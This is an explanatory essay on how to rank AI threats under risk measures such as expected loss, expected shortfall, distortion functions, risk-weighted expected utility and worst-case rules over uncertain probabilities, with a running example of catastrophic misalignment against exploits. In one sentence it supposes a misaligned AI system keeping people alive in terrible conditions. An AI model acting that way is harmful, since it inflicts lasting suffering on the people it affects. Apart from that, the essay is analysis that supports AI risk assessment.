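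The 97.5% figure therefore comes from an attempt to stay close to an older rule for banks, and AI risk has no older rule to match. Banks also apply it to short periods, such as ten days, where a one-in-40 outcome occurs about once every 400 days. Over five-year periods, a one-in-40 outcome would occur about once every 200 years. The Basel Committee proposed calibrating the measure to the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005, but nobody has a comparable record of misalignment catastrophes.

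Adoption has been slow. In June 2026 the European Commission postponed the new framework for three years to see how the United States and Britain would apply it (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Two banks already under the rules, Bank of Montreal and UBS, chose the standardised approach over their own models (Wood, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, 2026). The precedent shows that regulators can write expected shortfall into a rule, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the measure suits events that have never happened.

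### Applying it to AI

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research has to bound the worst outcomes, while mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. Navaie writes that the mean doesn't summarize what matters when losses have a long tail. Nuclear regulators don't judge safety by expected outcomes either.

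This is a good reason to give the tail extra weight, but it doesn't single out expected shortfall. Expected shortfall averages the worst 2.5% of cases rather than bounding the worst one, so nobody could tell from a score of $400 billion that misalignment might cost $10,000 billion. Navaie also thinks alignment lacks the base rates and well-defined failure modes needed to set a specific numerical threshold. Relevant data are scarce too. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

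Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calculated expected shortfall for a toy delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse, and delivering them. Since data on AI failures are scarce, Perrier borrowed distributions from similar processes and added a small chance of extreme failure wherever AI took over a stage. For picking, AI cut the typical time from 10 units to 8 but had a 2% chance of a very long delay. One set of simulations, which linked the stages through correlations, gave these totals:

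| Stages using AI | Mean | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| All three | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Using AI everywhere looks safest by value at risk and most dangerous by expected shortfall. Compared with using no AI, it lowers both the mean and value at risk but raises expected shortfall by 25%. This is the pattern that worries people about AI, but Perrier assumed the extreme failures rather than observed them. In a second model, where each stage moves between working and failed states, using AI everywhere made all three measures worse. The example shows that the choice of measure can change a decision about AI, but not how often it would.

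### The axiomatic case

Expected loss is coherent too, so coherence can't settle the choice between it and expected shortfall. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, looked for conditions that only expected shortfall meets, and proposed four:

- Monotonicity, as in the coherence axioms.
- Law invariance: the number depends only on the probabilities of losses, and not on which events cause them.
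- Prudence: if a series of models comes ever closer to the true loss, their numbers cannot settle below the true number.
- No reward for concentration: there is some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which the following holds. If two losses both take their largest values in that event, the number for the two together equals the sum of their separate numbers.

They proved that a measure that scores a guaranteed loss of $1 as 1 meets all four conditions if and only if it is expected shortfall at some level. The probability of the stress event fixes the level, so an event with a 2.5% chance gives a level of 97.5%. Subadditivity follows from the four conditions and does not have to be assumed.

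Value at risk meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, which expresses the idea that losses do not diversify each other when they occur together. In 2009 the largest daily losses on three American share indices fell on the same six of 252 trading days. A bank that held all three would get no diversification discount under expected shortfall calibrated to that year. If the misalignment catastrophe could happen only during a 2.5% stress event in which exploits also cost $60 billion, the two threats together would have an expected shortfall of exactly $460 billion. If they were independent, it would be about $458.6 billion.

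Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, called the fourth condition "arguably quite strong" and replaced it with a general aversion to concentration. By itself, the new condition leads to measures that combine expected shortfall with expected loss. Getting expected shortfall alone required three more standard axioms.

Expected loss also meets the conditions on monotonicity, law invariance and concentration, but it fails prudence. Suppose there is a series of tickets in which the first pays $1,000 billion with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the second pays $1 million billion with a chance of 1 in a million, and so on. Each has an expected gain of $1 billion, even though the chance of any payout shrinks toward zero. Expected loss therefore stays at minus $1 billion, below the true score of zero for a ticket that pays nothing. *Distortion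 Risk Measures* (Amarante and Liebrich, 2023) relates prudence to the regulatory aim of stopping large speculative gains from offsetting losses.

A ranking of harms includes no gains, so losses can't fall below zero. A standard result called Fatou's lemma then implies that expected loss also satisfies prudence, so it meets all four conditions. For ranking AI threats, the theorem is a good argument against value at risk, but it gives no reason to prefer expected shortfall to expected loss.

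Blier-Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different axiom. Suppose two institutions must take on two losses, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The toss adds risk, since either might get the worse loss. The axiom requires that some side payment, depending on how the coin lands, can make this added risk as small as the institutions like. Together with several standard axioms, this leaves only expected loss, expected shortfall and weighted averages of the two. Adding prudence again rules out all but expected shortfall.

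Expected shortfall also violates the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as the coin-toss example used for value at risk shows. At 97.5%, the 2% chance of losing $100 billion scores $80 billion, ahead of the certain $50 billion, but the toss changes the scores to $40 billion and $50 billion, which reverses the ranking. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that, among the monotone measures in the family they study, only expected loss satisfies both independence under a coin toss and positive homogeneity. Accepting independence therefore means rejecting expected shortfall, even if focusing on the worst 2.5% of outcomes seems natural.

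### The choice of tail

Critics can fairly call the tail level arbitrary. Even if it is tied to the probability of a stress event, someone must still decide how rare that event should be. In the running example the level hardly matters, since any tail below 30% gives the same ranking. But if the catastrophe had a 0.01% chance, misalignment would score $40 billion at 97.5% and $100 billion at 99%, while exploits would score $60 billion at both, so the ranking would depend on which conventional level was used.

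An analyst can respond by checking whether one threat has the higher expected shortfall at every level. If it does, the ranking doesn't depend on how large a tail the analyst chooses. Wang and Zitikis note that this condition is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, which means that everyone who dislikes risk would agree on the order. Neither exploits nor misalignment meets it, because exploits rank first when the tail includes more than 30% of cases and misalignment ranks first when it includes fewer. Publishing this crossover at least lets readers see how much the choice of tail matters.

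### Losses outside the tail

Expected shortfall at 97.5% averages the losses in the worst 2.5% of cases, so changes in the other 97.5% don't affect it as long as those cases stay milder than the tail. If the usual loss from exploits rose from $20 billion to $59 billion, expected loss would rise from $24 billion to $59.1 billion, but expected shortfall would stay at $60 billion. A government that has to pay for the damage in almost every period would find this hard to accept.

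Averaging the two measures fixes the problem. With equal weights, exploits score $42 billion and misalignment scores $205 billion, and an increase in ordinary losses now raises the exploit score. Blier-Wong and colleagues and Han and colleagues both give axiomatic support for combining the measures, so this is more than an improvised repair. It does require a second judgment, about the weight. In the running example, exploits rank first only if expected loss gets more than about 96% of the weight. A supporter of expected shortfall can therefore give up a lot of ground on this point without changing the order. (Expected loss is the expected shortfall of the worst 100% of cases, so the compromise is the simplest mixture of expected shortfalls.)

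### Losses inside the tail

Expected shortfall is risk-neutral within the tail. A 0.01% chance of losing $100,000 billion has the same expected loss ($10 billion) and the same expected shortfall at 97.5% ($400 billion) as the misalignment threat. Under this measure, a tenfold fall in probability exactly offsets a tenfold increase in the loss. But a loss of $100,000 billion is close to a year of world output, and people might not recover from it as they would from a loss a tenth of the size.

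More generally, if a threat has less than a 2.5% chance of causing any loss, its expected shortfall at 97.5% is 40 times its expected loss, so the two measures rank all such threats in the same order. Expected shortfall moves rare threats up relative to common ones but not relative to each other, which weakens the claim that it gives catastrophes special weight. It also inherits the problem of fanaticism, because if future lives make the expected loss from extinction astronomical, the expected shortfall will be astronomical too.

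Using a narrower tail can distinguish the two catastrophes. The average loss in the worst 0.01% of cases is $10,000 billion for the original threat and $100,000 billion for the larger one, but the same neutrality then applies to anything rarer than 0.01%. Another remedy is to give extra weight to the worst losses inside the tail.

A third option is to convert losses into badness before averaging. If badness is the square of the loss, the larger catastrophe scores ten times as high as the original. But this requires judging how quickly badness grows with the size of the loss, and anyone willing to make that judgment may not need expected shortfall, since expected badness with squared losses already ranks misalignment first.

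## The case for distortion measures

Expected shortfall at 97.5% gives equal weight to every case in the worst 2.5% and no weight to the rest. A *distortion measure* can change the weight gradually, so that the worst cases get the most weight but milder ones still get some.

If a loss cannot fall below zero, the expected loss is the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities:

E[L] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

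Each further dollar of loss adds the chance that the loss gets that far. A distortion measure passes those chances through a function g before adding them up:

ρ(L) = ∫ g(P(L > x)) dx.

The *distortion function* g never decreases, and it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. If g(0.001) is 0.03, a 0.1% chance counts as if it were 3%.

Exploits are certain to cost $20 billion and have a 10% chance of costing another $40 billion, so they score 20 + 40 × g(0.1) in billions of dollars. Misalignment scores 10,000 × g(0.001). The ranking therefore depends only on g(0.1) and g(0.001).

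Expected loss is a distortion measure that leaves probabilities alone, and *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) gives the functions for value at risk and expected shortfall:

| Measure | g(u) | Exploits | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | u | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| Value at risk, 99% | 0 up to u = 0.01, then 1 | $60 billion | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | 40u up to u = 0.025, then 1 | $60 billion | $400 billion |

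Every distortion measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity. Wirch and Hardy proved in 2001 that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if g is concave, a result that *Systemic Risk* (2019) restates. g is concave when each further percentage point of probability adds no more to it than the one before.

The function for value at risk fails this test because it jumps from 0 to 1, which is why two threats can score zero separately but not as a pair. The square root is concave, so a pair never scores more than the sum of its two separate scores. For example, two threats that never strike together, each with a 0.6% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, score about $7.7 billion each and $11 billion as a pair.

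If g is concave, g(0.1) is between 0.1 and 1, so exploits score between $24 billion and $60 billion. Misalignment always ranks first if g raises its 0.1% probability above 0.6%, and always ranks second if g gives it a weight below 0.24%.

### From choice theory to insurance premiums

Economists arrived at distorted probabilities by weakening the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Optimal risk allocation in a market with non-convex preferences* (2015) credits this change to Quiggin, Yaari and Schmeidler, who in the 1980s required independence only among *comonotonic* gambles. Two losses are comonotonic if neither ever rises when the other falls.

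Yaari's 1987 version is called the dual theory because it reverses the usual approach. Expected utility uses the probabilities as they are, but can treat a loss twice as large as more than twice as bad. Yaari's version instead transforms the probabilities and keeps the loss sizes unchanged. This helps anyone who wants a coherent measure, because distorting probabilities preserves translation invariance and positive homogeneity, while squaring losses breaks both.

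Insurers had a use for this because they charge more than the expected claim for risky policies. In 1995 the actuary Shaun Wang (a different Wang from Zitikis's co-author) proposed a premium based on a power function, g(u) = uʳ. *Measuring economic inequality and risk* (2015) notes that it is coherent for r between 0 and 1. A smaller r raises small probabilities more:

| r | Exploits | Misalignment |
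| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.9 | $25.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 0.7 | $28.0 billion | $79.4 billion |
| 0.5 | $32.6 billion | $316 billion |

The crossover is near r = 0.865. At that point, g raises misalignment's 0.1% chance to about 0.25% and the 10% chance of the larger exploit loss to about 13.6%.

Wang later introduced another function in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*. It is now called the *Wang transform*, and for losses it is

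g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, shifts the position by λ, and converts it back. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to −3.09. If λ is 0.3, the position moves to −2.79, which corresponds to 0.26%. The same shift turns 10% into 16.3%. Exploits then score $26.5 billion and misalignment $26.3 billion, so the crossover is just above 0.30. At λ = 0.5, misalignment leads by $48 billion to $28.7 billion.

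Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, interpreted λ as a market price of risk. If losses are normally distributed, the transform adds λ standard deviations to the expected loss, much as investors demand a higher return for a more volatile asset.

### Spectral measures and Kusuoka's theorem

*Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) derives the same family from expected shortfall instead. A weighted average of coherent measures is itself coherent, so an analyst can average expected shortfalls over several tails and get a new coherent measure. Acerbi called these *spectral measures*.

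To apply a distortion measure to the simulation of 1,000 five-year periods, the analyst sorts the losses from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Expected loss gives every period a weight of 0.1%. Expected shortfall at 97.5% gives the 25 worst periods 4% each and the others nothing. With the square root as g, the worst period gets about 3.2%, the next 1.3%, and the mildest 0.05%. If the worst period contains the only misalignment catastrophe, that period's weighted loss is $316 billion.

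Acerbi proved that a risk measure that takes a weighted average of cases, ranked from worst to best, is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, never increase from a worse case to a better one, and sum to 1. Acerbi summarizes this by saying that a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases".

The mixture of expected loss and expected shortfall at 97.5% is one example. With a weight of w on expected shortfall, exploits score 24 + 36w and misalignment scores 10 + 390w, in billions of dollars. The two scores are equal when w is about 0.0395, so a weight of 4% is enough to rank misalignment first.

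The power function is also a mixture, with weight r on expected loss and the remaining 1 − r spread over the expected shortfalls of narrower tails. At the crossover, expected loss still has about 86.5% of the weight, so someone can rank misalignment first without giving up much of the case for expected loss.

A measure is *comonotonic additive* if the score for two losses that always rise and fall together is the sum of their separate scores, with no discount for diversification. Kusuoka showed in 2001 that, for losses, the coherent measures that are also law-invariant and comonotonic additive are exactly the distortion measures with a concave g. Tsukahara summarizes the theorem in *Estimation of Distortion Risk Measures*.

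Anyone who accepts those conditions must use a mixture of expected shortfalls but can choose any mixture. To single out expected shortfall at one level, Wang and Zitikis had to deny the discount to more pairs of losses, including pairs that share only their worst event. Kusuoka showed that, even without comonotonic additivity, a law-invariant coherent measure equals the highest score given by some set of mixtures.

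The theorem assumes that events of every probability exist. According to *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013), it can fail when there are finitely many outcomes, but it still holds if the measure can be extended coherently to all finite distributions. A measure for ranking threats should work on any list of possible losses, so this requirement is a small restriction here.

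### Losses inside and outside the tail

When g is the square root, ordinary losses affect the score. If the usual loss from exploits rose from $20 billion to $59 billion, their score would rise from $32.6 billion to $59.3 billion, but their expected shortfall at 97.5% would not change.

The square root also gives different scores to the two catastrophes that have the same expected shortfall at 97.5%. A 0.01% chance of losing $100,000 billion scores $1,000 billion, while the original misalignment threat scores $316 billion.

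Mixing expected loss with expected shortfall at 97.5% can't separate these threats, because they score the same on both measures. To separate them, the distortion function g has to keep getting steeper as the probability approaches zero.

That makes the problem of fanaticism worse. The square root turns a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ into 1 in 10 billion, so an astronomical loss of future lives would dominate the ranking even more than it does under expected loss. A cap on the slope of g would prevent this, but it would also limit the premium for rarity, and the ranking among sufficiently rare threats would then come close to the one given by expected loss.

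### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a similar rule in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. On this view, a person's preferences depend on how good the outcomes are, how likely they are, and how much the person cares about the worse outcomes compared with the better ones. In a review of the book, Briggs (2015) stresses that Buchak presents this as a theory of ideal rationality, not merely a description of how people choose.

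The rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A person whose r(p) is p² avoids risk, because each chance of improvement gets a weight lower than its probability. If badness is measured in billions of dollars, the worst outcome for exploits is −60, with a 90% chance of doing 40 better, which gives −60 + 0.81 × 40 = −27.6. The worst outcome for misalignment is −10,000, with a 99.9% chance of doing 10,000 better, which gives about −20.

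Buchak's rule becomes g(u) = 1 − r(1 − u) when written as a function for losses. With r(p) = p², it at most doubles a small probability, so exploits still rank first, at $27.6 billion against $20 billion for misalignment. Misalignment would rank first only if the exponent exceeded about 3.1.

The main evidence for the rule is a pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. Mogensen (2024) describes it with 100 lottery tickets in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

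The two choices differ only in whether 89 of the tickets pay $1 million or nothing, and those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. Under the independence condition, they shouldn't affect the choice. No assignment of utilities lets expected utility fit both preferences, but Buchak's rule can fit both. If the prizes of $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) is p², the certain $1 million scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.9901. In the other choice, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the alternative scores 0.0121.

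The Allais choices might just be mistakes. Buchak (2017) answers in *Replies to Commentators* that many people stand by these choices after seeing the argument against them. In two experiments published in 1968, about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, while 80% in one and 50% in the other judged the written reasoning for them more logical than the reasoning for obeying independence. This is decent evidence that the attitude behind the choices survives reflection, though the number of people who hold it doesn't make it rational.

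### Choosing the shape

This theory does not determine the shape of g. Acerbi said that in finance, any weights that meet the conditions for coherence represent a legitimate attitude to risk. This gives an analyst more freedom than expected shortfall, which requires only a choice of tail level, and an analyst who already wants a particular ranking could choose g to produce it.

Mogensen reports that Buchak has suggested it is not unreasonable to care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. With that weighting, a power function for r has an exponent of about 2.6. Exploits would then score $29.5 billion and misalignment $25.8 billion, so even someone near the limit could rank exploits first.

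But the limit applies to how the two halves of cases are weighted, while the ranking depends on the 0.1% tail. The square-root function gives the worse half of cases only 2.4 times the weight of the better half, compared with three times for Buchak's p². It is less cautious by this standard, yet it ranks misalignment first by nearly ten to one, so a general sense of how cautious to be is not enough to choose g.

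Market prices are another possible guide. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a specified disaster happens, so the return they demand shows how they weigh rare losses. StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss* reports a World Bank study by Lane and Mahul that used data from about 250 such bonds. Misalignment overtakes exploits when its score reaches about 2.5 times its expected loss under the power function, or 2.65 times under the Wang transform, so the market multiple is just high enough to rank misalignment above exploits under either measure.

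This does not settle the order. Lane and Mahul found that prices also vary with the type of disaster and the state of the market. Wang also makes λ depend on how closely an asset moves with the market. A misalignment catastrophe that wrecked the world economy might call for a higher λ than exploits, but a measure that gave it a higher λ would no longer depend only on the loss probabilities.

Wang also found that the basic transform needed a further adjustment for uncertain estimates to explain catastrophe bond returns. The adjustment replaces the final normal curve with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails when there are fewer observations. With five observations and λ set to zero, the adjustment alone raises a probability of 0.1% to about 1.4%, and misalignment scores $136 billion against $25 billion for exploits. The resulting g is not concave, so the measure isn't coherent.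 The adjustment also depends on the number of observations, and no one has observed a misalignment catastrophe.

### Independence and self-defeating choices

Defenders of expected utility object that anyone who distorts probabilities is vulnerable to a value pump. Suppose a government can remove only one of two threats. Threat A is certain to cost $20 billion, and threat B has a 4% chance of costing $120 billion. With the square root as g, A scores $20 billion and B scores $24 billion, so the government plans to remove B.

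Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the remaining threat applies or a separate disaster costing $120 billion happens instead. Living with A now scores 20 + 100 × √0.5, or $90.7 billion. Living with B means a 52% chance of losing $120 billion, which scores $86.5 billion. The order has reversed, which violates independence. B's chance of disaster added a lot to the score on its own, but it adds less when there is already a 50% chance of an equally bad loss.

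Before the toss, the government would pay $1 billion to switch to B. If the toss then rules out the separate disaster, it would pay another $1 billion to switch back, so it would have spent $2 billion to end up with its original plan. If the disaster happens, it has spent the first $1 billion for nothing. Under expected loss, A is worse than B both before and after the toss, so the government never changes its mind. The same kind of reversal can make a ranking inconsistent from one year to the next.

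In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that a person who chose this way would be irrational, but attributes the irrationality to a failure to plan. A *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts the later change of mind and refuses the first swap, avoids paying twice to return to where they began. So does a *resolute* chooser, who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

Both methods have drawbacks. In the example, a sophisticated government keeps A although it would rather commit to B, and it would pay up to about $4 billion for a contract that stopped it from reconsidering. Briggs objected that sophisticated choosers may turn down useful information that comes with a bonus, although they could accept both and keep to their preferred option. Buchak replies that no one can make the later choice in advance. The better sequence was never available to people who can't bind their later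 selves, and those who can should be resolute. This answers the charge of irrationality, but a government whose leaders change every few years may find resolute choice hard to carry out.

The philosopher James Joyce raised a related problem about bets offered separately. Someone with r(p) = p² will pay at most 9 cents for a 30% chance of $1 but wants at least 51 cents to sell the same bet. If one bookmaker sells the bet for 10 cents and another buys it for 50 cents, this person rejects both offers and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak answers that a person who knows both offers are coming should consider them together, and would then accept both. If they don't know about the later offer, missing the profit doesn't show that they are irrational.

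Buchak's reply is harder to apply to a ranking, because the threats in a ranking are scored separately. If a government faced a hundred independent threats like exploits, their total would be close to normally distributed, and the Wang transform at λ = 0.3 would score them at about $24.4 billion each, instead of $26.5 billion when scored separately. Adding misalignment to that total would still raise the score by about $26 billion, because a $10,000 billion loss is far outside the total's ordinary variation. Misalignment would then rank above each of the other threats, although it ranks just below them when scored separately. An analyst who relies on Buchak's reply therefore needs to know which other risks the government faces.

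Another drawback is that the scores are flawed as estimates of actual value. Richard Pettigrew showed that for any set of risk-weighted valuations that departs from expected utility, some set of expected utilities has a smaller total squared error whatever happens. Buchak accepts this but replies that decision theory is supposed to rank options and need not estimate their actual value. That is a fair answer for a ranking of threats, but nobody should read the $316 billion score for misalignment as a forecast of damage.

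### Choosing for other people

Even if a person may decide how cautious to be with their own life, it is less clear that an analyst may choose g for the public. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that climate policy should give more weight to worse consequences while still counting better ones. The argument rests on the principle that when we choose for others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Applied to AI threats, this principle would favour a strongly concave g.

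Mogensen objects that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports weighting the risks to each person and then adding up the results, whereas a measure applied to the total loss adds up the harm first. A 0.1% chance that all 8 billion people die together and an independent 0.1% chance of death for each person expose everyone to the same individual risk, so respect for individual attitudes gives no reason to rank one above the other. But a square-root distortion applied to total deaths scores the shared catastrophe at about 253 million and the independent risks at about 8 million. Mogensen adds that the person-by-person method fails when the choice affects who will exist, as it does with extinction.

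Another difficulty is that the weights depend on which outcome is worst. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) assigns a chance of one in 10 million to a future in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery, and one in 100,000 to an equally long but happy future. Expected utility favours survival. With r(p) = p², the chance of the happy future counts as one in 10 billion and the chance of the miserable one counts double, so extinction can look like the safer option.

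The running example avoids this because it counts only losses from the two threats and treats the misalignment catastrophe as the worst outcome. An analyst who includes the whole future can't assume that the catastrophe is the worst outcome. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even strong risk aversion would not justify hastening extinction, since working directly on the risks that would make the future miserable may be better. Misalignment could be one of those risks if an AI system kept people alive in terrible conditions, and a concave g would then give it more weight.

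## The case for ranking without a single probability

Expected loss, expected shortfall and distortion measures all start from the same 0.1% probability of catastrophic misalignment and differ only in how they use it. That figure is illustrative, and a different one could reverse the ranking. Some researchers conclude that no measure built on a single probability distribution should be used to rank a threat like this.

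*Deep uncertainty* means that the evidence does not support one agreed probability distribution. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the observer is also ignorant of what is on the other three sides. Probability suits the randomness much better than the ignorance. Lohn thinks cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics to be useful, while ignorance dominates for existential risks from AI. On that view, a ranking can keep a single distribution for exploits but not for misalignment.

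An analyst could ask several experts and combine their answers into one figure, but the method used can decide which threat ranks first. Suppose one expert says 0.01% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 0.505%, which gives misalignment an expected loss of $50.5 billion and ranks it first. *Logarithmic pooling*, a method for experts who have studied the same evidence, averages the logarithms of the odds instead. It gives about 0.1%, for an expected loss of about $10 billion, and ranks exploits first.

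### Keeping the whole range

Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%. The expected loss from misalignment is then between $1 billion and $100 billion, compared with $24 billion for exploits.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a *unanimity rule* for such cases, which ranks one threat above another only if every distribution in the set agrees. Here they disagree, because exploits are worse if the probability is below 0.24% and misalignment is worse if it is higher. The rule leaves these two threats unranked relative to each other, but ranks both above a threat certain to cost $500 million.

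To get a full ranking, someone has to decide how much weight to give the worst case. If the worst case gets weight w and the best case gets the rest, misalignment scores 1 + 99w billion dollars, which exceeds $24 billion once w is above about 23%. Even a fairly optimistic person, who puts three quarters of the weight on the best case, would rank misalignment first.

### The worst-case rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. In one version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds are known.

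Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms in 1989 for a rule that fits these choices, *maxmin expected utility*. It scores each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions and picks the option with the highest score. If badness is proportional to loss, the rule scores a threat by its highest expected loss:

W(L) = max E_P[L], with P running over all distributions in the set.

Misalignment scores $100 billion and exploits score $24 billion.

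The axioms weaken the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The order of two options has to stay the same when each is mixed with a third option only if that third option has the same known odds whatever the truth turns out to be. Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

An example shows why someone might want this. Threat A costs $100 billion if one theory of AI development is right and nothing if a rival theory is right. Threat B does the reverse. An analyst with no idea which theory is right would rank A and B equal. A fair coin toss that picks one of them has an expected loss of $50 billion whichever theory is right. Full independence would still require the analyst to rank the toss as equal to A, even though the expected loss from A depends on the unknown theory and the expected loss from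 the toss does not. The worst-case rule scores the toss at $50 billion and each threat at $100 billion.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects this worst-case rule with Bewley's unanimity rule. The unanimity rule describes what the paper calls objectively rational choices, which a person can convince others are right. The worst-case rule describes subjectively rational choices, which others can't convince the person are wrong. Two conditions link the rules. *Consistency* requires the person to follow any unanimous ranking. *Caution* favours an option with known odds over an uncertain one unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every distribution.

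In the running example, the order follows directly from Caution. The exploit threat has known odds, and misalignment is not the milder threat under at least one of the distributions, so misalignment has to count as at least as bad. Anyone who finds that too quick is objecting to Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as much more demanding than Consistency.

### Coherent measures as worst cases

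The worst-case rule looks like a departure from the measures that banks use, but a *representation theorem* shows that every coherent measure already works this way. A measure ρ is coherent if and only if there is a set of distributions such that

ρ(L) = sup E_Q[L], with Q running over the set,

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value that the expected losses approach if none of them reaches it. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes the theorem also needs a continuity condition. *Shortfall Deviation Risk* (2015) credits that version to Delbaen and Inoue. The original 1999 paper by Artzner and colleagues had already shown that methods based on scenarios are universal in this sense.

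Subadditivity follows for the same reason as with expected shortfall: neither threat can do worse under the pair's worst distribution than under its own.

For expected loss, the set contains only the analyst's original distribution. For expected shortfall at 97.5%, it contains every distribution that makes no event more than 40 times as likely as the original does. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) proves this for a general tail level. The worst member puts as much probability as possible on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. It raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 0.1% to 4%, which gives the same $400 billion as before.

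| Measure | Highest chance of the $10,000 billion loss | Misalignment | Highest chance of the $60 billion loss | Exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 0.1% | $10 billion | 10% | $24 billion |
| Square-root distortion | 3.2% | $316 billion | 31.6% | $32.6 billion |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | 4% | $400 billion | 100% | $60 billion |
| Worst case over 0.01% to 1% | 1% | $100 billion | 10% | $24 billion |

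Expected shortfall treats the larger exploit loss as certain, even though nobody in the example disputes that its probability is 10%. The factor of 40 comes from the choice of tail and applies regardless of how much data exists on a threat. It does not measure how much experts disagree.

The set also depends on the starting estimate. If an analyst starts from 0.01%, expected shortfall covers probabilities only up to 0.4%, so the expert's estimate of 1% is outside the set and misalignment ranks below exploits. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that learn to avoid bad outcomes. If the estimated distribution is wrong, the true one may be outside the set that expected shortfall covers.

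They propose using a *credal set*, which contains every distribution plausible given the data, and guarding against large losses under all of them. They report that in tests on classification and reinforcement learning, this reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and lowered average performance only slightly. Combining expected shortfall with the range of 0.01% to 1% would put misalignment between $40 billion and $4,000 billion, so exploits, at $60 billion, would still fall inside that range. Expected shortfall doesn't remove the disagreement among experts, but it ranks misalignment first across most of the range.

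Löhr and colleagues set the size of the credal set according to the amount of nearby evidence. That works when a system has thousands of training examples. For misalignment, the same approach would keep every probability p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is above some cutoff, where n is the number of periods that have passed without a catastrophe. With a cutoff of 5%, one five-year period without a catastrophe rules out only probabilities above 95%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 such periods, or 1,500 years. The range for misalignment therefore has to come from arguments and expert judgment.

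### Giving weights to the experts

The worst-case rule treats an expert whom hardly anyone believes in the same way as one whom everybody trusts. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the analyst give each distribution a weight. For losses, their score is

E_μ[φ(E_P[L])],

where μ is the set of weights on the distributions and φ is an increasing function. The analyst first works out the expected loss under each distribution, then applies φ, then averages. A φ that curves upward means that the analyst dislikes not knowing which distribution is right.

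Suppose there are only two views of how likely misalignment is, 0.01% and 1%. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected loss, and misalignment ranks first when the 1% view has a weight above 23%. If φ squares its input, exploits score 24² = 576, the two views of misalignment score 1 and 10,000, and the threshold falls to about 5.8%. With a fourth power it falls to about 0.3%. As φ gets steeper, the model approaches the worst-case rule, under which any weight above zero is enough.

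The 23% here is a belief about which expert is right, whereas the earlier 23% was the weight given to the bad end of a range, which might reflect belief, caution or both. Klibanoff and colleagues criticize the worst-case rule for the same ambiguity. If one analyst uses a wider set of probabilities than another, nobody can tell whether that analyst knows less or is more cautious. Keeping belief (μ) separate from caution (φ) lets two officials with the same evidence find out that they differ only in caution.

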